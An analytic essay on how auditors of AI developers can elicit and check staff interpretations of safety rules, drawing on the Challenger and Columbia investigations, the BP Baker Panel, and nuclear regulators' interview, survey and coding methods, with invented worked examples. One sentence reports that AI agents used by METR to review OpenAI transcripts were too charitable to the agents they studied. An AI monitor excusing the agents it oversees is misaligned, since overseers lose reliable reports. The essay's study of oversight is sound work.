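Outsiders know when xAI removed its danger thresholds but not why, and an auditor inside a developer can end up in much the same position. The files may hold every release, test score and approval, but almost nothing about what the people involved thought they were doing. Many sociologists and anthropologists would call this a serious gap, because they think you can't properly describe what someone did, let alone guess what they will do next, until you know what it meant to them. But psychologists have given auditors good reason to doubt staff's explanations, since people are often wrong about why they do things.

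### The argument that auditors must ask

The argument that auditors must learn how staff understand their own situation is that what people do under a rule depends on what they take the rule to mean. Records usually show what staff did but not what they meant by it, so auditors who predict staff conduct from records alone may be wrong.

Suppose a safety framework requires new tests for every "major" release. One team takes "major" to mean a larger model, and another takes it to mean any model that can do something new. If every larger model so far has also had new abilities, the two teams' records will look the same. The difference will appear only when a small model has a dangerous new skill and only the second team tests it.

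In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Max Weber defined sociology as a science that interprets what people mean by their actions in order to explain the course those actions take. In one of his examples, anyone watching can see that a man is chopping wood, but he may be earning a wage, stocking up on firewood, enjoying himself or working off a fit of rage. An observer who wants to predict when he will stop needs to know which it is, because a loss of pay will stop him only if he is working for a wage. Weber adds that actions that look alike to an observer can have directly opposed meanings for the people doing them.

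In *The Interpretation of Cultures*, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1973) borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in which two boys each contract one eyelid. One has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend, but a camera would record the same movement. A third boy might be making fun of the wink, and might have practised in front of a mirror. Ryle calls a report of the eyelid movement a "thin description" and an account that includes what the boy was up to a "thick description". The entry "test waived" in a developer's release log is a thin description because it leaves out what staff were trying to do when they waived the test.

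Geertz also retells a story he heard in Morocco about events in 1912. Robbers had attacked a trader named Cohen. Under a traditional trade pact, he went into rebel territory with a local sheikh and came back with sheep that the robbers' tribe had agreed to pay him as damages. French soldiers saw him arrive with the flock, accused him of spying for the rebels, imprisoned him and took the sheep. They were right that he had been among the rebels and had their sheep, and they had heard his explanation, but they couldn't believe it. An auditor who asks staff for their account can fail in the same way.

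These texts support a weaker conclusion than the argument needs. Geertz describes culture as a context that makes actions intelligible, not a power that causes them, so he isn't offering a way to predict behavior. Weber wants causal explanations, but he calls even the clearest interpretation only a "peculiarly plausible hypothesis" until someone checks it against events. Geertz also insists that meaning is public, because nobody can wink without a shared code for winking. If he is right, an auditor can sometimes learn what a practice means from manuals, meetings and how colleagues react to it, without asking anyone about their private thoughts.

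### What a waiver meant at NASA

The best-known example supporting the argument comes from spaceflight. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of its booster rockets, had failed and let hot gas through. A presidential commission found that NASA had seen O-ring damage on flights for years, and that managers had gone ahead with this launch although engineers at a contractor objected to launching in cold weather. The commission's report left the impression that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule had broken rules and knowingly taken a chance.

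The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, looks back on her long study of the decision. She started it because she believed the commission and wanted an example of organisational misconduct. She picked three of the most controversial apparent rule violations to analyse closely. In the thirteenth month, she discovered that all three actions had complied fully with NASA's rules.

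One misunderstanding concerned the word "waive". After serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters. A project manager then waived the constraint before each of the remaining flights that year, though nobody had fixed the problem. Members of the commission were angry because they took "waive" to mean "ignore". But a waiver at NASA was a signed and recorded document that first required an extra review of the engineering risk. The constraint existed to ensure that review took place, so staff who issued the waivers were following the rule the commission thought they had broken.

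The commission made similar mistakes with other terms. The physicist Richard Feynman, one of its members, was astonished to find "acceptable risk" on the boosters' engineering charts and accused NASA of playing Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same phrase on the charts for other shuttle parts. A NASA document written before the first flight explained that some risk would always remain, and that engineers had to decide before each launch whether they could accept it. An engineer's warning of "catastrophe" also sounded stronger to outsiders than to his colleagues, because "catastrophe" was an official category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts. When NASA's engineers and managers were really worried, they told each other that they might have "a bad day".

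Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly treated new damage as a possible danger, analysed it, and then redefined it as an acceptable risk, but she did not conclude that the insiders were right. Each safe return made it easier to accept a little more damage next time. She calls this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat as normal what outsiders would consider a departure from safe practice. The engineers who opposed the final launch had produced the earlier risk assessments themselves, and managers had not bullied them into it.

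An auditor at NASA in late 1985 who understood the waivers as the commission later did would naturally have predicted that managers would keep breaking rules, and recommended enforcing the rules or replacing the managers. With Vaughan's understanding, the auditor would have expected people to follow every rule and still fly with worse and worse damage, which stricter enforcement would have done very little to prevent.

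After the Challenger accident, NASA transferred or retired the managers responsible. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after staff had grown used to foam breaking off and hitting the craft. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, argues that the two accidents had nearly the same organisational causes. But Columbia is only weak evidence that the first investigators failed because they misunderstood the staff, because NASA also never gave its new safety office the authority that the commission had asked for, and political and budget decisions in Washington undermined other reforms. Vaughan also had hindsight, and nobody knows whether someone with her understanding in 1985 would have predicted the Challenger disaster.

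Vaughan's sources also complicate the claim that records can't reveal meaning. She learned what a waiver was from NASA's rules and procedures, and she found the explanation of "acceptable risk" in the National Archives. She used records to test the popular idea that NASA had a reckless culture, and they showed that launch delays were frequent and that the booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had once started a two-month delay. She relied heavily on what people said, too, in public testimony, in 160 interviews by government investigators and in her own interviews. But she waited until 1992, six years into the project, to interview the five most important managers, because she wanted to learn enough first to ask better questions than the commission had.

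An auditor may need to know how staff understand a practice, but can sometimes learn this from documents instead of interviews. This worked at NASA partly because the agency wrote down so much and a presidential commission could demand all of it. An auditor at an AI developer will probably find fewer documents that explain what a word means, and has no comparable power to demand them.

### What people take for granted

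Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist, described three levels of culture. The surface level consists of things a visitor can see, such as forms, offices and meetings. The second level consists of the values that people profess. The deepest consists of assumptions so familiar that nobody thinks to mention them. At NASA, the risk charts belonged to the surface level, the commitment to safety was a professed value, and the belief that every shuttle flies with known flaws was an underlying assumption.

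Schein's distinction gives auditors a reason to look beyond the records, and also to distrust the first thing people say in an interview. Staff who are asked politely about safety will usually answer with the values everyone professes. The assumption that matters may come up only when the auditor asks about something staff find too obvious to explain.

Safety researchers such as Erik Hollnagel make a related distinction between "work as imagined" and "work as done". People who write procedures imagine the job from a distance, while those who do it have to cope with broken tools, missing information and conflicting demands. A developer's procedure might require two people to review every alarm, when in practice the second signs whatever the first has signed. An auditor could discover this by sitting with the reviewers for an afternoon. The distinction therefore supports watching people work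 at least as much as asking them about it.

### Why staff may be poor guides

A release manager might answer honestly when an auditor asks why she approved an exemption from testing, and still be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed psychological experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When people explain their own behaviour, they often seem to infer a plausible cause, much as an observer would.

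In one experiment, people took a series of painful electric shocks during a learning task and then repeated the task. The experimenters gave some of them a good reason to continue and others a flimsy one. Those with the flimsy reason learned faster the second time and had weaker physical reactions to the shocks, apparently because they had talked themselves into finding the shocks less bad. Yet they didn't report significantly less pain than the others.

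Another experiment is more worrying for an auditor. People wrote essays against their own opinions, believing they had freely chosen to, and their opinions moved towards what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. An auditor who asks whether a team's standards have slipped may therefore get a sincere "no" even when they have slipped a long way.

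Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report their reasons accurately when the real influence is prominent and seems a plausible cause. A release manager might well mention a launch date, which everyone talks about and sounds like a reason. She is less likely to mention that the exemption form takes five minutes and the test request two hours, or that the last three exemptions went smoothly.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and incomplete, and argues that its data don't hold up once you allow for demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that lead people to behave as they think the experimenter wants. Even if Nisbett and Wilson are right, their evidence mainly concerns why people respond as they do. The release manager may be wrong about why she made a particular decision but still know what her team counts as a "major" release,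 so an auditor can rely more on her answer about the latter.

Staff may also know the truth but not say it. Loyalty can keep them quiet even when they don't fear retaliation. Vaughan draws on research finding that engineers tend to adopt the beliefs of the organisations they work for, partly because their specialised skills make it hard to move elsewhere. Many AI researchers can change employers more easily, so this may apply less to them. Coaching is a simpler problem. If a developer knows auditors are coming and circulates a preferred way to describe exemptions, ten matching interviews are little better evidence than one.

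NASA is a strong example for this side too, because its staff's framing was sincere, widely shared and wrong. The framing also kept NASA's external safety panel from checking it properly, because the panel inspected only at intervals and generally heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already defined it as serious. An auditor who relies on a developer's staff to say which incidents matter would be in the same position.

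An auditor who spends months trying to see things as staff do may also become too sympathetic. Vaughan wrote her book so that readers would gradually learn NASA's rules, technology and language. In her words, "They would be acculturated". Such readers can better understand the launch decision, but they may also be less shocked by it. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had objected most vigorously to the launch, told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He thought her explanation left no room for anyone to have chosen differently. The AI agents that METR used to read OpenAI's transcripts were also too charitable to the agents they were studying.

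A false account can be very coherent. Geertz remarks that nothing is as coherent as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story. If a team's explanation accounts neatly for every exemption, auditors have reason to check it before they believe it.

Finally, an auditor can often avoid the problem by testing a company's controls, as well as its models, directly. To learn whether an engineer could ship an untested model, the auditor can try to ship a dummy release without test results and see whether the software blocks it. A block like this also makes staff's interpretations matter less, though they still matter somewhat because someone can usually override the block or decide what counts as a test.

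### When an audit becomes a ritual

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* describes how, from the early 1980s, auditing in the United Kingdom and North America spread beyond company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power calls audits "rituals of verification". As Mökander summarises the argument, auditors do look into possible fraud, but their main function is to produce comfort. Mökander thinks this can be useful, since a regular and open procedure can help people with competing interests trust one another. However, an audit can also reassure people without reducing the risk.

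For example, an AI developer's auditors might ask for evidence that somebody reviewed each exemption. The developer would create a review form, staff would learn to fill it in quickly, and the next year the auditors would count the forms and find them all complete. Power's later *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024) describes the audit trail as a "formative process", which suggests that keeping records for auditors changes the organisation as well as documenting it.

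Power's argument mostly supports those who want auditors to look beyond records. If staff produce paperwork for the auditor's benefit, the auditor needs another way to learn what the paperwork means to them. But the argument gives no reason to think that interviews avoid this problem. An auditor could interview twelve employees, hear from all twelve that safety comes first, and report that the audit included staff interviews. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, which used coarse answer options, showed how staff opinion can also produce comfort.

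A reader can get some idea of whether a check was a formality by asking which results would have changed the auditor's conclusion. If nothing staff said in interviews could have changed it, the interviews were a formality. The same reasoning applies to document reviews and model tests.

### Eight exemptions in forty releases

A hypothetical developer's safety framework requires a full red-team test before every release but allows exemptions. Over two years the developer has made 40 releases and granted 8 exemptions, a rate of 20%. If the next release were much like the earlier ones, an auditor could use this record to estimate its chance of being exempted, without speaking to anyone. With so few cases, the 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about 10% to 35%, but the estimate would still be useful.

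The eight exempted releases had three features in common: each was a small update of an existing model, the model could use outside tools such as a web browser, and the developer had already announced the launch date. None of the other 32 releases had any of these features, though a real log would be messier. The next release, however, has only the last two. It is a major new model that uses tools, and the developer has announced its launch for Thursday.

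Three employees might explain the eight exemptions in three different ways, and each explanation fits the log perfectly.

| What exemptions are for, according to staff | What staff will probably do this time | Chance of an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| "There was nothing new to test." | Run the full test, because this model is new | 5% |
| "That test is useless for models that use tools." | Grant an exemption and run their own checks by hand | 80% |
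| "We had a date to hit." | Grant an exemption and ship the model | 90% |

The percentages are invented too, but none of them is close to 20%. An auditor who considered the three explanations equally likely would put the chance of an exemption at about 58%, the average of the three. That figure would still leave out an important difference between the second and third explanations. Both lead to an exemption, but somebody examines the model before it ships in only one of them.

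Suppose the auditor asks the release team, who reply that there was nothing new to test. This is the most respectable of the three answers, so people might give it even if it weren't true. Say the team would give this answer 90% of the time if it were true, 30% if they thought the test was useless, and 60% if they were trying to hit a date. The auditor should then raise the probability of the respectable explanation from a third to a half, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6) = 0.5. The forecast chance of an exemption falls from 58% to about 46%. The interview has helped, but the forecast has moved much less than if the auditor had simply believed the answer, which would have brought it down to 5%.

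An embarrassing answer would be stronger evidence. Suppose the team would admit to rushing for a date 30% of the time if that were the real reason, but would say so only 5% of the time if they thought the test was useless and 2% if there had been nothing new to test. If they do say so, the probability that the date is the real reason rises from a third to about 81%, and the forecast chance of an exemption rises to about 84%.

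Checking the files more closely would probably settle more than another round of interviews. If staff did their own checks by hand, they probably left notes. If they were rushed, they may have asked for the exemptions only after the company announced the dates. But the auditor has to think of an explanation before looking for evidence of it. An experienced auditor might have thought of all three, while someone new to the company could easily miss the one about tools. The real explanation could also be a fourth that only an insider would think of, such as that a manager approves every request from one particular team.

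The auditor could also write down the three forecasts and wait until Thursday. Weber recommends a similar check, comparing the interpretation with what people go on to do. One release won't prove much, because both the second and third explanations predict an exemption. The auditor would also have to look for the hand-run checks. If the model is dangerous enough, waiting to see whether anyone tests it is too risky.

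### Which conclusions need staff framings

The case that auditors must learn how staff understand their own situation is much stronger for some conclusions than for others. The first five rows of the table below cover the five kinds of claim an auditor might check, from a model's abilities to how people would behave in a new situation. The last row adds a claim directly about what staff think.

| Claim | Are staff framings needed? | Main reason |
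|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous ability | Dispensable | The auditor can test the model |
| A safeguard exists | Dispensable | The auditor can inspect the code and try the live system |
| The safeguard works | Useful | Tests and logs provide most of the evidence, but people may handle the alarms |
| The developer has followed its framework | Dispensable for precise rules, often necessary for vague ones | Dates can settle whether a test came first, but not what staff counted as "significant" |
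| People would act well in a case they have not met | Necessary for a confident yes | Past conduct may fit several explanations that predict different things |
| Staff feel free to object | Necessary | The claim is about how staff see their situation |

Even when auditors don't need to know how staff understand their situation, knowing it can save time. If an engineer mentions that a test breaks whenever a model uses a browser, the auditor may avoid a week of confusing results. But the auditor could reach that conclusion without the engineer, and should be able to defend it without citing her.

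An auditor can sometimes apply a vague rule without asking staff what it means. If the rule depends on whether a model gives "significant" help to an attacker, the auditor can set a threshold and judge whether the model crossed it. That would show whether the developer met the auditor's standard. To find out whether the developer applied its own standard consistently, the auditor would need to learn what that standard was from interviews or from messages written at the time.

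The fifth claim is easier to refute than to support, so an auditor may be able to reach a confident "no" without learning how staff understand their situation. To reach a confident "yes", the auditor needs to know what staff think they are supposed to do when the launch date and the test result conflict. Even then, the forecast may be wrong. An auditor who can't learn how staff understand the rules should report lower confidence instead of guessing about the company's culture.

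A few weeks after the Challenger disaster, an engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but that he was not "of that grade structure". A launch record could have shown his silence, but not his belief that objecting was a job for someone more senior. Because he spoke after the disaster, regret could have changed how he remembered the decision. An auditor would learn more about whether staff feel free to object by asking them before anything goes wrong.

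An auditor does not have to accept what staff say in any of these cases. "The team regards these exemptions as harmless" and "These exemptions are harmless" are separate findings and need separate evidence. An auditor can establish the first by listening to the team, reading its messages and watching what it does. The second depends on the models and on what the skipped tests would have found. An auditor who merges the two may repeat the team's comforting mistake. The team's belief is still useful to the auditor when it is false, because it is one of the better clues to what the team will do next.

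A good auditor at NASA in 1985 would have needed to report both that the engineers sincerely considered the O-ring damage an acceptable risk and that, as the commission later found, neither NASA nor its contractor understood why the damage was happening. Knowing what the engineers believed would have helped to predict that they would keep launching, while knowing that the cause was not understood would have helped to predict that a launch might eventually go wrong.

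## How can auditors elicit and check staff framings?

Auditors of AI developers can borrow methods for learning how staff understand their work from investigators in oil refining and nuclear power. Those investigators already have several, and they have a good idea of how each one fails.

The most detailed example followed an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent panel with full access to data, corporate records and employee interviews. BP agreed and paid for it. James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, chaired the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel. It set out to understand BP's "values, beliefs, and underlying assumptions" about safety at all five of its US refineries, and left the causes of the explosion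 to others. During 2006 the Panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people, ran an anonymous survey and reviewed over 340,000 pages of documents. Technical consultants examined how the refineries managed their hazards.

| Refinery | Hourly workers and contractors interviewed | Managers, supervisors and professionals interviewed | Survey responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carson | 60 | 88 | 1,031 of 1,544 (67%) |
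| Cherry Point | 75 | 45 | 1,078 of 1,450 (74%) |
| Texas City | 91 | 88 | 3,467 of 4,553 (76%) |
| Toledo | 58 | 68 | 531 of 751 (71%) |
| Whiting | 76 | 60 | 1,292 of 2,000 (65%) |

One of the main findings was that BP had taken its falling injury rates as a sign that the refineries were safe. But those rates mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which can be rare at a refinery even as the risk of an explosion grows. BP's executives "apparently believed" that they were dealing with the larger risks properly, according to the Panel's report as quoted by The Independent. Like NASA's engineers, they seem to have sincerely held a mistaken framing.

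In nuclear power, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published guidance in 2016 for organisations that want to assess their own safety culture. According to IAEA's *ISCA review mission*, the agency also sends in outside teams, which combine interviews, questionnaires, focus groups, document reviews and observation into an "image" of the culture and compare it with the agency's standards. In the United States, assessors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can examine a plant's safety culture after the plant's performance has slipped. Their instructions, revised in April 2025, are unusually practical.

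### Documents and messages

Auditors should usually read internal documents before they talk to anyone, because people who know a company's vocabulary ask better questions. The documents also show what the company rewards. NRC assessors ask for a sample of staff performance reviews with the names removed, the basis for managers' bonuses, and minutes of meetings about budgets and safety. They may count how many reviews mention a decision about safety, or how often managers stress production instead in their emails. An auditor at an AI developer could count how often people mention the launch date in messages before a launch, and how often they mention an unfinished test. Such counts are crude, since a team that already agrees to wait for a test may say little about it.

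Official documents tend to flatter the organisation. The IAEA warns that they may not reflect how people think if the organisation wrote them mainly to satisfy outsiders. Messages between colleagues are more candid, but they are full of jokes and often lack context, and people may switch to phone calls once they know an auditor will read what they write. The auditor can reduce both problems by requesting every message in a given channel from a period before the audit was announced, and by asking two of the participants what an odd phrase meant.

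BP generally withheld the performance contracts, personnel evaluations and disciplinary records that the Baker Panel asked for, though it supplied some examples and described others orally. Nobody ran a general search of BP's email. The Panel thought that BP had acted in good faith. But performance contracts are some of the best evidence of what a company wants from its managers, and a spoken summary is a poor substitute for reading them.

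### Interviews

In a semi-structured interview, the auditor covers the same topics with every interviewee but follows up freely. This lets the auditor compare answers and still hear about things they hadn't thought to ask about.

Questions about events usually work better than questions about attitudes, since almost everyone will say that safety comes first. NRC assessors ask interviewees whether they have faced a conflict between safety and production, what they did, how their supervisor reacted, and whether they would do the same again. They also ask whether interviewees have the authority to stop work and have used it in the past year. An auditor learns more from a red-teamer at an AI developer who says "I asked for a delay once, and I wouldn't do it again" than from a high score on a questionnaire. NRC assessors should know every official channel for raising a concern but not mention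 any of them when they ask where an interviewee would take one, because an auditor needs to find out if employees can't name the hotline.

Interviewees may protect themselves or air an old grievance, and a badly worded question can suggest an answer to them. The NRC therefore doesn't let its assessors rely on a single interviewee's account unless another source confirms it.

Who else is in the room can also affect what staff say. The Baker Panel's staff met hourly workers for 60 to 90 minutes with no company lawyer or union representative present. They made no transcript and promised to do all they could to protect confidentiality, but said they couldn't guarantee it. BP's lawyers did sit in on interviews with senior refinery managers, corporate managers, and any other manager who wanted one there. The Panel believed that people in all these groups were generally candid, but it is hard to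 see how it could have been sure about the managers, since few people will criticise their boss in front of the company's lawyer. The Panel did record who attended, so readers can allow for this.

### Who gets interviewed

Suppose a developer has 400 staff, and 20 of them have a serious concern about the release tests. An auditor draws 30 names at random. The chance that none of the 30 shares the concern is

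(380/400) × (379/399) × … × (351/371) ≈ 0.20

so the auditor has about an 80% chance of reaching at least one person who does. If management picks the 30, the auditor may reach none, because there are 380 people to choose from who have no such concern. As with hand-picked records, this can happen without any dishonesty, for example if managers suggest people who explain things well.

Although the auditor has an 80% chance of reaching at least one of the 20, the chance of reaching two or more is only about 45%, so the auditor could easily end up with one witness and nobody to back them up. Some of the 20 may also be unwilling to tell a stranger about the concern. If only 10 would, the chance of reaching at least one of those 10 is about 55%. The NRC advises interviewing roughly 10% of the people concerned, which here would mean 40 interviews and an 88% chance of reaching at least one of the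 20. Raising that chance to 95% would take 55 interviews.

Drawing names separately from each team often takes fewer interviews. If all 20 worked in the same team of 25, three random interviews in that team would reach at least one of them more than 99% of the time. The auditor should also let anyone get in touch, as the NRC does and as METR did with its open call on Slack at Anthropic. Hearing from volunteers is a good way to learn that a concern exists, but it doesn't reliably show how common the concern is.

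Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for auditing them. They started with their own professional contacts and sometimes followed up referrals. This was a sensible way to find out which tools auditors use and what they find difficult, but relying on referrals inside a developer could leave an auditor interviewing only one group of friends.

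At four of BP's refineries, the Baker Panel's staff chose hourly employees to interview from lists that the company and the union had drawn up together. At Cherry Point, where hourly employees had no union, BP drew up the list alone. Cherry Point also got the Panel's best verdict on openness between managers and workers. The Panel also had a survey that every worker could answer, including those BP had left off the list, so BP's choice of names is less likely to explain the verdict.

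### Group discussions

Group discussions can bring out things that staff would not think to mention alone. If an auditor asks six engineers what counts as a "major" release and they disagree, the auditor learns that the term has no settled meaning. The auditor can also see who defers to whom. The IAEA notes that when power relationships distort a discussion, the distortion is itself informative.

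In a group discussion, two people may do all the talking while everyone else agrees with them. The NRC tells its assessors not to use groups for sensitive topics, or when participants are worried about confidentiality, so a group is the wrong place to ask whether people are afraid of their manager. For other topics, the assessors pick participants at random, ask about any substitutes, and ask managers to leave if they turn up. If there are enough people, they hold two groups from the same part of the organisation, each led by a different assessor. At the end, the assessors tell participants how to contact them privately, so that anyone who kept quiet can still talk to them.

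### Anonymous surveys

Surveys are the best way to learn how widespread a view is. The Baker Panel asked workers how far they agreed with 65 statements. It worded some so that agreeing was a bad sign, such as one saying that workers "don't bother to report" minor incidents. This makes it easier to notice people who tick "agree" for every statement. Workers could also answer "?" if they didn't know or had no opinion. If 75% of answers are positive and 25% are "don't know", that indicates a very different workplace than if the other 25% are negative. The options in Anthropic's staff survey were too coarse to make distinctions of this kind.

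The Panel treated the answers as evidence of what workers perceived, not as facts about the refineries. It couldn't say whether BP was worse than its competitors, because no other company had taken the survey, but it could compare refineries and jobs within BP. It also set a demanding standard, treating about 20% negative answers as enough to deserve management's attention. A company might be happy with 60% positive answers about job satisfaction, but not about whether people can warn of an explosion.

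A common problem with surveys is that some people don't answer. Suppose 240 of the developer's 400 staff complete a survey, and 30 of them report that they are afraid to speak up. That is 12.5% of those who answered, but the share of all staff who are afraid could be anywhere from 7.5% (30 of 400), if none of the other 160 is afraid, to 47.5% (190 of 400), if all of them are. The auditor can't narrow that range without knowing something about the people who did not answer.

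The gap of 40 percentage points equals the share of staff who didn't respond, so surveying a bigger company would not shrink it. The IAEA warns that response rates below 70% can compromise a survey's validity, and two of BP's five refineries fell below that rate. Even a 70% response rate leaves a gap of 30 points. In the Baker survey as a whole, 72% of the workforce responded, so if 20% of the answers to a statement were negative, anywhere from about 14% to 42% of the workforce could hold that negative view.

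The non-respondents might be the most frightened people in the company or the busiest. To find out, the auditor could pick 40 of the 160 at random and persuade them to answer the one question about fear. If 10 of the 40 said they were afraid, the plausible range for the share of all staff who are afraid would narrow to roughly 13% to 24%. The auditor would need to know who hasn't answered an anonymous survey. An outside survey firm can solve this by recording who has returned a form and storing that list separately from the answers.

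### Watching meetings

An auditor who sits in on a launch review can see whether anyone discusses the red team's findings or the chair just asks "Any blockers?" and quickly moves on. The auditor can also see what happens to anyone who raises a blocker.

People behave better when someone is watching. Observers also make mistakes, and the IAEA thinks the greatest danger is generalising from too few cases. It adds that specialists tend to notice mainly what belongs to their own field. A security expert, for example, might record every careless remark about passwords and miss that nobody under 30 spoke. The NRC assigns two assessors to observe each area. It probably also helps to stay for weeks, until people stop performing, and to compare the meetings with minutes from before the auditor arrived. An embedded assessor can do this much more easily than someone who visits for two days.

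### Reconstructing a past decision

Auditors can probably learn the most about how staff would handle a future decision by reconstructing a real one with the people who made it. The NRC requires its assessors to include follow-up studies of past events. OpenAI's decision to restart its evaluations in July 2026, two days after it opened a security investigation, would be an obvious candidate for this kind of reconstruction.

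The auditor would first build a timeline from messages and logs, then go through it step by step with each participant alone, asking what they knew at that point, what else they could have done and what would have changed their mind. The auditor would bring the participants together only after these interviews, to discuss where their accounts differ. If the group met first, its members would probably settle on one version and forget that they had remembered events differently.

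The main weakness is hindsight. Once people know how a decision turned out, they find it hard to recall how uncertain they were, and the essay experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described suggests they may not notice their own views changing. The auditor should therefore trust messages written at the time over memory when the two conflict. It also makes sense to reconstruct at least one decision that turned out well, because the team may have been just as careless then and got lucky.

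### Coding the answers

After 40 interviews, the auditor has hundreds of pages of notes, and a few vivid quotations are likely to have too much influence. To guard against this, the auditor can code the notes by labeling each relevant passage and then comparing all the passages that share a label.

Ojewale and colleagues used descriptive codes for what people talked about and values codes for the attitudes and beliefs they expressed. If an engineer says "We skipped that test in March and nobody minded," a descriptive code might be "skipped test" and a values code might be "test is a formality". Staff framings will mostly show up in the values codes. Ojewale and colleagues also developed their codes from the interviews instead of fixing them beforehand, which is important for framings because an auditor who starts with a list of labels may have none for an explanation that only an insider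 would think of.

Two people should code the same answers separately, since one person tends to find what they expect. The IAEA wants each reviewer to draw up themes independently before the team combines them. Having one person assign labels and another review them takes less work, and Ojewale and colleagues did this when they classified audit tools. This method is fine for recording whether a tool is open-source, but a reviewer who has already seen an answer labeled "afraid" will find it easy to agree with that label. The same risk arises when an auditor uses AI agents to do the first reading, as METR did at OpenAI.

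Agreement between coders can look better than it is. Imagine that two coders read 100 answers and each marks 10 as showing fear of speaking up. They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds excellent. But only five answers have both coders' marks, and each coder has marked another five that the other has not. Two people who each marked 10 answers at random would agree on about 82. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement goes beyond chance:

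(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.44 is mediocre. The coders should then discuss the ten disputed answers. They often find that the label is vague, so that one coder may think "I'd pick my moment" shows fear while the other thinks it shows tact.

Disagreement among staff can also disappear when auditors combine their notes. The IAEA's guidance includes an imaginary example with three focus groups. In the first, people from different levels of the organisation are constrained with one another, while the second shows "open communication". The combined list of themes includes subcultures, poor coordination and a lack of mentoring, but leaves out the open communication. The example is only a short illustration, but auditors could easily leave out a real dissenting view in the same way. They can avoid this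 by keeping a separate list of everything that doesn't fit the combined themes.

### Checking one kind of evidence against another

The NRC requires its assessors to examine each aspect of safety culture with at least two methods and at least two people working independently. It calls a conclusion valid if different methods give consistent results, and reliable if different assessors do.

A discovery at BP's Whiting refinery shows what each kind of evidence can contribute. In March 2006, the Baker Panel's consultants found pressure between several rupture disks, which are meant to burst when pressure gets too high, and the relief valves beyond them. They considered this an imminent hazard. They then checked the operators' quarterly logs for the previous two years, and every log recorded higher pressure than intended at seven of the eight disks. BP corrected the problem quickly.

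Establishing the hazard required no interviews, and the logs proved that somebody had kept measuring the pressure. But an auditor can't tell from the logs why the readings did not lead to a repair. The operators may have come to think the pressure was normal, or they may have reported it and given up when nothing happened. The first problem calls for training and the second for better managers, so an auditor would have to talk to the operators to know which to recommend.

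Two methods can also agree because they share a flaw, for example when managers have coached the staff who take part in both the interviews and the survey. The auditor gets a much better check from evidence that the same people could not have shaped, such as messages from last year or the timing of requests in a log.

Different methods can give conflicting results even when each is accurate. If a survey shows little fear but interviews in one team reveal a lot, the fear may be limited to that team. The IAEA expects any large organisation to have several subcultures, and it advises assessors to describe what they find before they judge it. An auditor who has already decided that a company is reckless will probably read every mismatch as a cover-up.

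### Corrections and dissent

Interviewees should have a chance to correct the record. The NRC invites people in its focus groups to get in touch later to clarify or revise what they said. This catches misunderstandings, and it matters more when nobody has made a transcript, as in the BP interviews. But someone might withdraw a true statement after talking to their manager, so the auditor should keep the original note alongside the correction and ask privately about any large change. Companies should also have a chance to correct mistakes, but they shouldn't control the conclusions. The Baker Panel let BP comment on factual accuracy and kept the final say over the report.

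A dissenting view is harder to publish without exposing the person who holds it. The NRC's assessors warn participants that describing an event in which only they were involved may identify them even without a name. The Baker Panel promised not to publish survey results for any group of fewer than 15 people, so it generally didn't report separate results for three types of job, including maintenance planners and trainers.

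An AI developer's red team might have nine members. A threshold of 15 would hide their answers, which could be the most important in the survey. Leaving out the red team's row may not be enough to keep those answers confidential. If the auditor publishes results for a department of 40 and also for the 31 people in it who aren't on the red team, anyone can work out the red team's results by subtraction. A better solution is to combine the red team with similar teams and check every published total for this problem.

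When reporting interviews, the auditor can attribute doubts about the results to "people with direct knowledge of the tests", as long as enough people fit that description to avoid identifying the source. The auditor can also show the passage to the source before anyone else reads it, since an insider will notice clues that an outsider would miss. Interviewing many people who have no criticisms also helps, because a manager who sees a list of 40 interviewees learns very little about who dissented. If the report still can't include the dissent safely, the auditor may be able to find and cite a document that supports the same point.

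The auditor should not leave out dissent just because only one person expressed it. The NRC's rule against relying on one uncorroborated interviewee is a reason to look for corroboration. If the engineer who doubts the tests is right, the evidence is probably in the test results.

### Proposals for AI audits

Raji and colleagues proposed similar methods in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which sets out a procedure for a company's own auditors to follow before the company launches an AI system. One step borrows from ethnography, in which researchers study a group by spending time with it. The auditors interview people close to the system's development and gather documents to find gaps that need closer examination. The procedure predates today's frontier developers, and it was designed to check products against a company's ethical principles, not to prevent catastrophes. Its reason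 for talking to engineers still holds, though. Each decision in a large project can look sensible to the people who made it, even when the decisions together cause harm.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, apply the same idea to frontier developers. They adopt Homewood and colleagues' four kinds of sources and argue that an auditor without the operational kind, which includes interviews and incident records, can confirm that a safeguard is well designed but not that it works in practice. They call operational evidence the only way to detect a gap between written procedures and what people do. That seems too strong, because an auditor can learn from a system log that someone closed 200 alarms in an hour, though not why.

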